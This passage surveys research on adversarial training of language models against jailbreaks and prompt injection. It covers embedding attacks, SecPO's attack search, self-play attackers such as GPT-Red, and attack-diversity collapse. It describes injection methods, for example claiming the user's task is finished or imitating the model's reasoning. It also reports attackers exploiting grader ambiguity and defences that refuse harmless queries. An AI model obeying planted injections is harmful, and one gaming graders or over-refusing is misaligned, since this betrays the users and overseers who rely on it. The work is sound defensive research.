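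In He and colleagues' experiments, latent training protected all three models against GCG better than CAT did. The attack's success rate was 2% after latent training versus 8% after CAT on Llama 3.1 8B, 10% versus 35% on Qwen 2.5 3B, and 14% versus 19% on Pythia 1.4B. Clean accuracy was two to three points lower. These tests used suffixes that an ordinary search can find, so they don't show whether latent training would remove a hidden trigger.

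Latent training still takes a lot of computation, about two-thirds of it for the eight PGD steps. To reduce this, He and colleagues ran the attack on a smaller copy of the model and applied the resulting alterations to the full model. They made the copy by removing a quarter of the neurons in the layers between the attention blocks, choosing those with the smallest product of activation and gradient because these affect the loss least. They also froze the original weights and trained only a tiny module that corrects the activations.

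This saved 29.6% of the operations on average, but only 16% on Llama 3.1 8B. It also weakened the defence, raising the success rate of GCG attacks from 2% to 15% on Llama, from 10% to 26% on Qwen and from 14% to 33% on Pythia.

The choice of which neurons to remove from the copy made a large difference. On Pythia, when a random quarter were removed, GCG still succeeded 95% of the time, almost the same as with no defence. When half were removed, it succeeded 89% of the time, even with the better selection rule. When alterations found on the copy no longer worked against the full model, training on them improved its robustness very little, which is consistent with the standard account.

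GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the module corrected only the last token's activations, and 26% of the time when the module corrected the last 20 tokens. Later layers use attention to combine information from many positions, so an attack on an uncorrected token can still affect the output.

### Adding text attacks and weighting the hard examples

A continuous attack makes small changes to a request's embeddings, while a person can rephrase the request entirely. MixAT, which Dékány and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains models on both jailbreak text and altered embeddings. A plausible reason for combining them is that the text attacks provide new starting points, and the embedding attack then searches near each one.

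*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on 40 harmful requests. On Zephyr 7B, GCG succeeded on none of the requests after MixAT, compared with 15% after the released version of CAT. On Llama 3 8B, it succeeded on 12.5% after MixAT and 2.5% after CAT, so adding text attacks did not always help, though the difference on Llama is only four requests.

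Zhang and colleagues' own method, WARDEN, leaves the attack unchanged and gives harder examples more influence on each update to the model. Ordinary training minimises the average loss in a batch. WARDEN minimises the highest weighted average that is possible within a limit on how far the weights may depart from equal. Example $i$, with loss $L_i$, therefore gets a weight proportional to $\exp(L_i/\tau)$. With losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3, the last example gets 71% of the weight at $\tau=1$ and 29% at $\tau=10$. The most effective version recomputes $\tau$ for every batch.

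On Mistral 7B, WARDEN lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) over four attacks from 44.1% to 20.6% with CAPO, and from 10.0% to 5.8% with CAT. Utility hardly changed in either case. On Zephyr with CAPO, it lowered the ASR from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the model answered only 47.5% of 40 simple harmless queries, down from 97.5%. One version reached an ASR of 0% on Llama 3 with CAT, but the share of harmless queries answered fell from 100% to 65%. Some of the reported robustness therefore comes from a greater tendency to refuse.

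Too much emphasis on hard examples also hurt robustness. The attack success rate rose again when Zhang and colleagues let the weights become more unequal. With a fixed reweighting setting, the rate was 53.6% on Mistral with CAPO, which was worse than with no reweighting. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' results on hard photographs, although WARDEN measures difficulty under attack.

### Six failures on prompt injection

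The clearest evidence against embedding attacks comes from an appendix to *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which otherwise trains on text attacks. *SecPO* trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a user's instruction and ignore instructions planted in the accompanying data. The baseline used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on static attacks, which are injections written from fixed templates. DPO raises the probability of one response relative to another while keeping the model close to its original behaviour.

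For the continuous version, they inserted ten vectors into each injection, at random gaps between sentences or at its end. The vectors started as the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". Five or ten gradient steps adjusted them to make the model more likely to obey the injection, and a DPO update then trained the model to follow the user instead.

Chen and colleagues tested each model on 9,160 tasks with six fixed injection templates, and counted the attack on a task as successful if any template worked. The other columns measure utility without an attack, using two tests each of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

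| Training attack | ASR | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | GSM8K | Minerva Math | AlpacaEval2 | SEP utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.1% | 46.5% | 23.7% | 82.9% | 49.2% | 23.7% | 55.4% |
| Static text | 1.8% | 46.7% | 24.2% | 84.4% | 48.8% | 24.0% | 55.9% |
| Random gaps, 5 steps | 7.0% | 45.3% | 33.3% | 82.6% | 48.8% | 18.3% | 60.7% |
| Random gaps, 10 steps | 4.4% | 40.4% | 23.7% | 79.8% | 45.0% | 17.2% | 57.0% |
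| Between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3% | 45.2% | 34.3% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 18.4% | 57.8% |
| Between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2% | 25.9% | 23.2% | 69.7% | 44.5% | 16.9% | 50.2% |
| End of injection, 5 steps | 4.4% | 46.7% | 24.8% | 83.5% | 48.9% | 19.6% | 54.8% |
| End of injection, 10 steps | 2.2% | 38.9% | 25.3% | 80.4% | 46.4% | 17.0% | 50.0% |

All six configurations had a higher ASR than static training. Using ten steps instead of five always lowered ASR, but it also lowered nearly every utility score. The drop was worst for the placement between sentences, where accuracy fell from 83.0% to 69.7% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and from 45.2% to 25.9% on MMLU-Pro. AlpacaEval2 scores were lower than after static training in every configuration. The two high scores on GPQA Diamond may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the undefended model's score was 18.0% to 30.3%.

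An important limitation of the experiment is that it used fixed templates, which are close to what the static model trained on and leave almost no room for improvement. Adaptive attacks succeeded against the same static model in 85% to 95% of cases. Chen and colleagues did not run those attacks on the six continuous models, so any of them could be more robust to adaptive attacks than the static one. The loss of utility doesn't depend on the choice of attack and is the stronger reason to reject these configurations.

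### Why it may work for jailbreaks and fail here

The results differ partly because the studies compared continuous training with different baselines. The jailbreak studies used an undefended model. Chen and colleagues used training on plain text, which already worked well against the test attacks and had almost no effect on utility. By that standard, some of the jailbreak results might also count as failures, since Fu and Wang's models lost a large part of their win rates.

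The size of the attack is a less likely explanation. The optimiser that Chen and colleagues used moves each coordinate by at most roughly the learning rate, 0.0005, per step. Over ten steps, a vector with 4,096 coordinates can move by up to about 0.32, over six times the limit in Fu and Wang's runs.

The remaining explanations are conjecture, and no experiment has separated them. One is that the model learns the wrong cue for ignoring injections. A harmful request stays harmful when its embeddings move slightly, so the right answer is always a refusal. An injected instruction may be harmless in itself, and the model should ignore it only because of where it appears in the input. If every injection in training contains ten vectors that match no text, the model could learn to ignore instructions near such vectors and pay less attention to position. It would then do worse on injections made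 of ordinary words, which fits the higher ASR. This would resemble label leaking in one-step training, where a network recognises the attack's pattern.

The loss may also be a cause. DPO keeps the model close to the undefended model's behaviour on the injected input, which is the behaviour that training should remove. CAPO instead compares the attacked model with the original model on the unattacked prompt. Chen and colleagues' own loss makes a similar change, but they tested continuous attacks only with DPO.

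Embedding attacks can also be used to train defenses against prompt injection. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) trains a small classifier to find and delete malicious sentences before an agent reads them. A separate encoder with fixed weights turns each sentence into a vector and computes how much the embedding of the user's query and the whole document changes when that sentence is removed. The training attack alters the combination of these two by one gradient step from a random start.

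Without adversarial training, adaptive text attacks on an agent with this detector succeeded 8.0% of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks. Adversarial training could reduce this to 0% with a modest loss of utility. Training on attacks on the vectors gave nearly the same trade-off between security and utility as training on paraphrases written by a language model, though paraphrases usually preserved slightly more utility.

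The detector's task is closer to image classification, because each input has a fixed label and a single vector represents the whole sentence. A paraphrase may well move that vector only a little, so an attack on vectors would cover many real rewordings. The encoder's weights also stay fixed, so training can't weaken the attack by rescaling the embeddings. Both differences could explain why the method worked here, but Liu and colleagues did not test either.

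## Searching for attacks and training a model to write them

For their main experiments in *SecPO*, Chen and colleagues trained on injections made of ordinary text. A language model writes an injection, receives the defender's response, and revises its attempt. This search needs the defender's responses but not its gradients, so it still works when the defender samples its tokens or calls other software. But the defender has to write a full response to every attempt. Other teams train the attacker model itself by reinforcement learning, so it gets better at writing attacks over the whole run.

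### A search with 240 tries per example

Each training example in *SecPO* combines a user's instruction, the data it applies to, and an unrelated instruction planted in that data. Eight parallel searches refine the planted text over 30 rounds. In the first round, each search fills in a different template, such as a claim of authority or an appeal to urgency. The defender, the model being trained, responds to all eight versions with its current weights. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each response from 1 to 10 for how far it carries out the planted instruction, and suggests improvements. In each later round, an attacker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, receives the recent attempts, responses and scores, and writes a new version for each search. *SecPO* then trains the defender on the highest-scoring of the 240 versions.

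The search adapts PAIR, and its graded score partly replaces the gradient. Nearly every early attempt against a fairly robust defender fails, so a verdict of success or failure could not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The graded score can, but it only ranks versions the attacker has already tried. The attacker model has to rely on its general knowledge of language and persuasion to choose what to try next.

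The judge's mistakes do less harm here than in a program that trains only on attacks marked as successful. Chen and colleagues trained on the selected injection whether or not it worked, because the correct response is always to follow the user's instruction. A wrong score can therefore lead to a weaker training attack, but the target response is still correct.

### A reference model that never saw the injection

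The target response $y$ is what the undefended model writes when the data contain no injection. The response to avoid, $y'$, is what it writes when it receives the planted instruction as an ordinary request. Training should make $y$ more likely than $y'$ on the injected input $\tilde x$. Write $G_\theta(\tilde x)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid\tilde x)$ for the model's preference for the correct response, and $G_0$ for the same quantity in the undefended model. With $x$ for the clean input, both DPO and the SecPO loss have the form $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$ and

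$$m_{\text{DPO}}=\beta\big[G_\theta(\tilde x)-G_0(\tilde x)\big],\qquad m_{\text{SecPO}}=\beta\big[G_\theta(\tilde x)-G_0(x)\big].$$

The losses differ only in the input on which they evaluate the undefended model. DPO uses the injected input, so a defended model can get a low loss merely by being much better than a very insecure one.

For example, let $\beta=0.1$, as in Chen and colleagues' runs. Suppose the undefended model prefers the correct response by 80 on the clean input, but prefers the wrong one by 40 on the injected input. Partway through training, the defender prefers the correct response by 30 on the injected input. The DPO margin is then $0.1\times(30+40)=7$, while the SecPO margin is $0.1\times(30-80)=-5$. An example with margin $m$ has its gradient scaled by $1-\sigma(m)$, which is 0.001 for DPO and 0.993 for SecPO, so DPO has almost stopped training on this example while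 SecPO continues at nearly full strength.

For any single example, the gradients of the DPO and SecPO losses point in the same direction and differ only in size. SecPO gives extra weight to the examples where the injection changes the undefended model's preference most. A higher learning rate would not have the same effect, because it would raise the weight of every example equally. In training runs on static attacks, DPO lowered the log-probability of the wrong responses to about $-400$ and SecPO to about $-700$.

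Chen and colleagues derive the loss from an ideal model that responds to an injected input exactly as the undefended model responds to the clean one. Nobody has such a model, but its probabilities on the training data can be computed by running the undefended model on the clean input from which the program made each injected one. The derivation also assumes that preferences between responses follow a particular statistical model, and Chen and colleagues note that their fixed pairs may not satisfy this assumption.

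A model that behaves as if the injection were absent would wrongly omit the injected sentence when a user asks it to translate or proofread the text containing it. The method also requires software that marks which parts of the input the user trusts, so it does not cover tasks where the model has to work this out from the context.

### What the search costs

The training set has 19,157 examples, so 240 tries for each make about 4.6 million defender responses. Training Llama 3.1 8B took 18 hours on 16 H200 data-centre GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. Half of the GPUs trained the model and the other half ran the search, generating about 70 responses per second. Each try also needed a judge call and, after the first round, an attacker call. These add up to roughly nine million paid calls to Google's models, which ran on Google's hardware.

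Chen and colleagues rejected gradient-based token search because it took too much computation. They put the fastest such methods at about one GPU-minute per example, which would be about 319 GPU-hours for the whole training set. Their own search used 144 GPU-hours, less than half as much, but that figure excludes the computation behind the paid calls, so the total saving in computation may be small.

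A better reason to choose this search is that its attacks are prompts written by a language model, which are closer to what a human attacker would write. R2D2 trained on attacks found by token search and remained weak against such prompts. The search is also easy to run in parallel. Its 30 rounds must run in sequence, but with 256 examples per weight update, each round can process 2,048 responses at once.

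Some of this computation achieved little. One pass through the training set takes about 75 weight updates, and the search rarely found an effective injection after update 30, so about 60% of the examples went through 240 tries with little success. Stronger attacks could still break the finished model, so the defender was not fully robust after update 30. A search that stopped early on easy examples and ran longer on hard ones might use the same amount of computation better.

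### Separating the attacks from the loss

Chen and colleagues tested three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 tasks with attacks not used in training. The genetic attack keeps a population of injections and uses a language model to write new ones based on the best. PISmith uses reinforcement learning to train a separate small attacker against each defender. A task counts as lost if any allowed attempt succeeds.

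| Test attack | Static attacks, DPO | Searched attacks, DPO | Searched attacks, SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic, 800 tries | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| TAP, 800 tries | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| PISmith, 10 tries | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Mean | 89.6% | 28.2% | 10.5% |

Stronger training attacks cut the mean attack success rate to about a third, and the SecPO loss then cut the remaining rate by more than half. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with SecPO on static attacks, so it is unclear how much the loss would achieve without the search. The loss made less difference against two attacks that use the model's weights. Replacing DPO with SecPO lowered the success rate of GCG from 8.7% to 5.8% but raised that of the other attack from 9.7% to 10.6%.

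The genetic attack and TAP resemble the training attack because they also prompt a language model and use scores to guide it. PISmith, whose success rate fell the furthest, is a more independent test, although it had only ten tries per task.

Average utility over six benchmarks hardly changed, from 46.9% for the undefended model to between 47.1% and 47.5% for the three defended ones. Training on embedding attacks had done much more damage. Training on searched attacks with DPO lowered one score, AlpacaEval2, from 24.0% to 19.4%, but with the SecPO loss the score was 23.7%.

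The success measure is unusually strict. A response had to contain a word specific to the planted instruction, and all nine judge calls, spread over three models, had to confirm that the attacked model had followed the instruction. Chen and colleagues read 1,024 outputs and found no errors in these verdicts. Searching for the word alone would have counted 67 failed attacks as successes, often because the word occurred inside a longer one. A strict rule can miss partial successes, but it keeps false positives from accumulating over 800 tries.

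### Reusing the attacks on a larger model

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on injections the program had already found against the 8B model, so training required no new search and no attacker or judge calls. It took seven hours on eight GPUs. The mean attack success rate under the same three attacks was 9.2%, compared with 92.6% after training on static attacks.

By the standard account, old attacks should become less useful as training changes the model's weak points. The stored attacks may avoid some of this problem because the program found them against successive versions of the 8B model, so they include attacks on both weak and hardened versions. Fresh attacks against the 27B model might have worked even better, but there was no search against that model for comparison.

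The choice of loss mattered more when training included stored attacks. The genetic attack still succeeded on 60.9% of tasks with DPO, compared with 13.3% with the SecPO loss. DPO with stored attacks made the model slightly weaker against the six simple templates, with an attack success rate of 5.5% instead of 2.9%. Adding stored attacks to SecOPD, a different method that trains a model on its own responses, also lowered the genetic attack's success rate, from 86.7% to 34.4%.

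None of the training examples involved tools, but the protection carried over to software agents. On 80 AgentDojo tasks with up to 800 tries each, the genetic attack succeeded 63 times against the 27B model trained on static attacks and 7 times against the *SecPO* version. On DTaP-Bench, a set of 1,838 agent tasks with fixed injections, ASR fell from 45.9% to 7.6%. The attacks that still worked often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP-Bench, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

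### Training the attacker

A search starts again on every example, and the attacker model's weights stay the same however many attacks it writes. Reinforcement learning stores what works in those weights. Let $a$ be an attack, $R(a)$ its reward and $\pi_\phi$ an attacker model with weights $\phi$. The gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\phi}\big[R(a)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\phi}\big[R(a)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(a)\big].$$

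The defender affects this formula only through the reward, a single number, so computing the gradient requires differentiating the attacker's probabilities but not the defender. In practice, the program samples several attacks, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score above average.

Suppose an attacker uses two styles of attack equally often, and one succeeds 30% of the time and the other 10%. If a single weight controls the choice through a logistic function, the gradient of the overall success rate with respect to that weight is $0.5\times0.5\times(0.3-0.1)=0.05$. With a learning rate of 10, the average update raises the better style's share to 62% and the overall success rate from 20% to 22.4%. Further updates would push that share towards 100%, a simple form of mode collapse. OpenAI described the same difficulty in earlier work, where automated attackers often repeated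 known strategies or produced new ones that did not work.

An attacker trained against a fixed defender also specialises in that defender's weaknesses. Self-play addresses this by training both sides at once, so the attacker has to find new weaknesses as the defender removes the old ones.

### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use a single model as both attacker and defender. Their method, Self-RedTeam, targets jailbreaks. The model receives a short request and rewrites it as a more deceptive prompt. It then responds to that prompt as defender, without access to the reasoning it produced as attacker. A classifier scores the exchange, and one update trains the shared weights on both roles.

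Half of the idea comes from game theory. The defender tries to maximise a reward $r$ between $-1$ and $1$, which is negative for harmful responses, and the attacker tries to minimise it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. According to Self-RedTeam's theorem, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt at such an equilibrium, assuming that a plain refusal always earns a reward of 0.

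Let $V$ be the defender's average reward at equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching strategies. The defender could earn 0 by refusing everything, so $V\ge0$. The attacker could send any single prompt every time, but this cannot push the defender's reward below $V$. The defender's reward is therefore at least $V$, and so never negative, on every prompt, including those the attacker does not use at equilibrium.

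This guarantee depends on conditions that training may not meet. "Safe" means safe according to the reward model, so the guarantee doesn't cover prompts that exploit the reward model's errors. If the defender samples its responses, the guarantee applies only to their average reward. A defender that gives a good response worth 0.5 nine times out of ten and a harmful one worth $-1$ otherwise averages 0.35, which satisfies the condition. The attacker must also be able to find any better prompt, which is the inner maximisation again. Liu and colleagues concede that a perfect equilibrium may be hard to reach in practice.

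The reward used in training is also different from the one in the theorem. It depends on whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. If each part is worth 1 point, the main cases are:

| Prompt | Response | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Safe, without a refusal | 0 | 0 |
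| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows discourage the defender from refusing everything. For this to work, the attacker has to write harmless prompts that look suspicious as well as harmful ones that look innocent. The attacker might change a request's intent while rewriting it, for example by making a harmless request harmful, so it gets an extra reward for keeping the original intent. Both roles also get a reward for using the right format. With these additions, the two rewards no longer sum to zero, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't strictly apply to it.

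In Liu and colleagues' experiments, self-play made the model more robust than training on attacks from a static attacker did. Sharing weights between the attacker and defender saves memory, but the finished defender has also been trained to write jailbreaks. Developers who want to release a model may prefer to keep the attacker separate.

### Getting an untrained attacker started

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce attacks that the attacker already produces from time to time. Rewriting a request is easy for a language model, but constructing a full task for a software agent is harder. In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) ask the attacker for a consistent set of user request, tool definitions and tool outputs. Their untrained attacker could not do this reliably. They solved this cold-start problem by first training it on about 10,000 adversarial tasks written by a stronger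 model and about 10,000 harmless ones. They then trained the attacker and the defender against each other.

The defender runs each task several times. In each run, it gains or loses 1 point depending on whether it acts safely, and another depending on whether it completes the legitimate part of the task. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average score. The defender may therefore learn nothing from the most successful attack, a problem that doesn't arise in training with gradient attacks.

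Here the defender learns by comparing its runs on the same task. If it runs a task four times and gets $-2$ every time, the attacker gets 2, the highest possible reward, but the defender's update is zero because all its runs were equally bad. If the defender instead gets $2,-2,-2,-2$, the attacker gets only 1, but the defender has one good run to imitate. In *SecPO*, the loss supplies a correct response for every example, so the defender can learn even from an attack that always succeeds.

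Wang and colleagues therefore give more weight to tasks on which the defender's results vary. If a seed produces $M$ tasks and $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the defender's rewards on task $i$, the weight is

$$w_i=1+\lambda\,\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\max_j|s_j-\bar s|},$$

where $\bar s$ is the average of the $M$ deviations and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. In a group with just the two tasks above, the unbeatable one gets a weight of $1-\lambda$ and the other a weight of $1+\lambda$. The program applies these weights to the updates of both models.

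The experiments on Qwen3-8B separate the contribution of a trained attacker from that of the weighting. The frozen attacker in the second row was first trained on examples, then wrote new tasks throughout the run, but its weights did not change during the run. All the benchmarks test agent safety except ALFWorld, which tests planning without attacks.

| Training | ASR, Agent-SafetyBench | ASR, MCP Security Bench | Accuracy, ALFWorld |
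|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 60.4% | 30.3% |
| Frozen attacker | 31.0% | 38.6% | 30.9% |
| Trained attacker | 22.9% | 32.9% | 36.7% |
| Trained attacker, weighted tasks | 17.8% | 31.3% | 43.7% |

Training the attacker lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 8.1 points on one safety benchmark and 5.7 on the other. It helped little on AgentDojo, where the frozen attacker had already brought ASR down from 22.2% to 6.7% and the full method reached 6.2%. Applying the weighting only to the attacker gave the lowest ASR on Agent-SafetyBench, 14.1%, but reduced accuracy on ALFWorld to only 29.1%.

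The two models were far from an equilibrium at which the defender is safe. Joint training raised the attacker's success rate against the original defender from 55.8% to 92.6%, and the final defender still failed on 49.8% of the final attacker's tasks. The final defender scores much better on benchmarks because they use fixed attacks.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has applied self-play on a far larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker that started from GPT-5.5, the company's strongest model at the time. They trained it with roughly as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models, and call it the largest safety training run on record. It targets mainly prompt injection, with some training on jailbreaks. One round of training works as follows:

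1. The program picks a task, such as a coding job or a web search, and one defender from a pool of models.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, usually the output of one tool, and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking private data.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tests it on the defender, and revises it before submitting a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject invalid attacks, which earn a reward of 0.
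5. The program inserts the final attack into the defender's task and lets the defender continue from there.
6. The attacker earns a reward for achieving its goal, and the defender for resisting and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In the third step, the trained attacker runs a search itself. After each test, it receives the defender's actions and often the defender's token probabilities, and it can write small programs to generate variants of an attack. In an experiment with an untrained attacker, revising one attack over successive tests worked better than using the same number of tests on independently written attacks, and the advantage grew with the number of tests.

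Without the fourth step, the attacker could earn rewards for attacks that no outsider could carry out. The checks limit the attacker to changing one tool output or a few unimportant files, and they can also require a particular format or length. For jailbreaks, they reject prompts that only ask for a translation of forbidden content already in the prompt, because the response would give the user nothing new.

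Automatic checks can't catch every trick. In one environment, the defender had instructions to avoid Unicode symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this, so some of the measured successes are grading errors.

Attackers that faced a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, a problem known as mode collapse. The pool of defenders was a response to this problem. Against a varied pool, an attacker does better if it first tests which weaknesses the current defender has.

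### Frozen and trained attackers

To find out whether the attacker needs training, Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker. The first was a frozen model that wrote attacks from a prompt, the second was a frozen model that could also test and revise its attacks, and the third was trained through self-play with the defender. The self-play defender improved fastest on held-out tests and ended up the most robust.

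This comparison is more relevant to *SecPO* than the one in *AgentSafeEvo*, where the frozen attacker received no feedback from the defender. It suggests that training the attacker has some benefit beyond search by a prompted model. But OpenAI did not test Chen and colleagues' search, and its experiment used direct injections in chat messages. Nobody has compared a prompted model given 240 tries with a trained attacker that uses the same total computation.

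Later versions of OpenAI's attacker were also better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender. This matters because two models in self-play can cycle through the same strategies, each losing the ability to counter those that the other has stopped using. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others.

### Results for GPT-5.6

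All the results for GPT-Red and the models trained on its attacks are OpenAI's own, and outsiders cannot repeat the training because the company keeps GPT-Red internal. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), compares GPT-Red with human attackers on a set of prompt-injection scenarios that it had not trained on. With GPT-5.1 as the defender, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. Much of this lead may come from testing attacks on the defender. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human attackers with a single untested attack, and did considerably better when it could test. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

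OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. For at least one set of attacks, it trained GPT-5.6 on the half with the lower success rate and kept the stronger half for testing. The reported results vary greatly with the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeed |
| GPT-Red in the held-out injection scenarios | Fewer than 4% succeed |
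| Injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | 95.9% resisted, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Stronger attacks, and datasets and task types left out of training | More than 50% resisted, and up to 89% |

The 0.05% mainly shows that GPT-5.6 resists the attacker whose attacks it trained on. The last row is a harder test, and a substantial share of its attacks still succeeded, although Wallace and colleagues say that label errors keep any model from a perfect score. OpenAI also reports that the training did not reduce the model's general capabilities or make it refuse legitimate requests more often.

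Some outside evidence on earlier models fits OpenAI's account of steady progress. OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from predecessors of GPT-Red, since GPT-5.2 according to the paper and since GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. Chen and colleagues' genetic attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 11.3% of the 80 AgentDojo tasks, while an earlier study had reported 86% for GPT-5.2 with a search of the same kind. However, the two tests used different reasoning settings and the models differ in many other ways, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the generated attacks.

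*SecPO* claims that nobody in the literature had reported success with adversarial training against prompt injection. GPT-Red had reported it about three months earlier, and Chen and colleagues cite it later in their paper as a proprietary method. The claim is easier to defend if it is limited to methods that others can run. ARLAS, an earlier open attempt at self-play for web agents, gained only about one percentage point on AgentDojo, even against static attacks. Chen and colleagues have released their code, stored attacks and trained models. They estimate that a full run of the genetic attack on the 80 AgentDojo tasks costs less than $200 with cheaper attacker and judge models.

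## Checking that the generated attacks are varied enough

Developers who harden a model with generated attacks usually train on every attack that worked. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker model that succeeds more often supplies better training data. In three of four comparisons, the more successful attacker produced the less robust model.

### A larger collection and a weaker model

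RL-Hammer and PISmith are two published attackers trained by reinforcement learning. In a comparison of the two, each wrote prompt injections against an undefended model in 560 simulated agent tasks, and every successful injection was saved. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer made twice as many attempts but succeeded in only 33.39% of the tasks and produced 4,282 successful injections. Their results against Llama 3.1 8B were close. PISmith succeeded in 27.32% of the tasks with 1,783 injections, and RL-Hammer succeeded in 25.18% with 1,671.

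He and colleagues then trained each model on each collection in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a task with the injection present and trains it to repeat the actions it took on the clean version. Reinforcement learning lets the model choose its own actions and gives a reward of 1 if it completes the user's task without carrying out the injected one, and 0 otherwise.

They tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks that neither collection contained. ChatInject uses fixed texts that imitate chat formatting, while TAP and the genetic attack each had about 250 tries per task. The table gives the highest of the three attack success rates (ASR).

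| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 tasks) | 47.5% (19 tasks) |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% (6 tasks) | 12.5% (5 tasks) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10 tasks) | 27.5% (11 tasks) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% (6 tasks) | 20.0% (8 tasks) |

Only the top row shows a large difference. If the two sets of 40 results were independent samples, the standard error of that difference would be

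$$\sqrt{\frac{0.475\times0.525+0.275\times0.725}{40}}\approx0.106,$$

so the 20-point gap is about 1.9 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. The samples are not really independent, because both models faced the same tasks. If the 11 tasks that one model lost were all among the 19 that the other lost, the gap would be 2.8 standard errors. If the two groups of tasks did not overlap at all, it would be only 1.5.

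The 40 tasks are also unusual because He and colleagues picked ones on which simple attacks had already broken the undefended Qwen3-4B, so they call the result a stress test. Undefended Llama was less vulnerable on these tasks. The genetic attack succeeded on 17.5% of them and TAP on 7.5%, so reinforcement learning on either collection may not have made it much safer.

This evidence shows that a collection with two-thirds more attacks, covering twice as many tasks, can bring no visible improvement, but it is too weak to show that additional attacks do harm.

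### One trick in many wordings

He et al. suspect that PISmith's extra successes came from mode collapse, with the attacker reusing the same few tricks on more tasks. A common trick in prompt injection is to claim that the user's task is already finished. If that works on most tasks and every success earns the same reward, the attacker gets no extra reward for finding another trick.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the narrowing during training for jailbreaks. For each harmful goal $b$, let $d_b$ be the average distance between the embeddings of different attacks with that goal. Attack diversity retention (ADR) compares the trained attacker with the same model before training:

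$$\mathrm{ADR}=\frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained})}.$$

After 24 updates, ADR was between 0.61 and 0.63 in three runs, so the attacks had lost more than a third of their spread. Over the same period, the share of goals on which the first attack worked rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, ADR first climbed to 1.41 and 1.66, so an early check would have been falsely reassuring. Tava decided when to stop after seeing that ADR had fallen, so the final values may be slightly too low.

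In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava compared a frozen defender with one that trained alongside the attacker. After 12 updates, ADR was 0.50 against the frozen defender and 0.89 against the changing one. Tava ran each version only once, but the result suggests that a changing defender delays the loss of variety. All the attackers in *PIPETTE* trained against frozen models, whereas OpenAI used a pool of defenders for GPT-Red partly to avoid this problem. In every update, the successful attacks were also less varied than the full set, so a training set that keeps only the successes is less varied than what the attacker writes.

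### Why rewards for different wording fall short

RL-Hammer and PISmith both include measures against repetition. RL-Hammer can reward its attacker for attacks that share few words with each other or have distant embeddings. RL-Hammer reports that the attacker earned these rewards by changing capital letters or putting irrelevant text in front of the same trick. PISmith gives a bonus for less predictable tokens, but the bonus shrinks once attacks begin to succeed, which is when the attacker starts to repeat itself.

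Other teams have had similar trouble. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that several methods for keeping token choices random did not make the attacks more varied, and suggests rewarding new strategies instead. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a penalty for similar attacks made the attacker slightly less successful on the kinds of goal used in training but more successful on other kinds. With different settings, the same penalty made training collapse.

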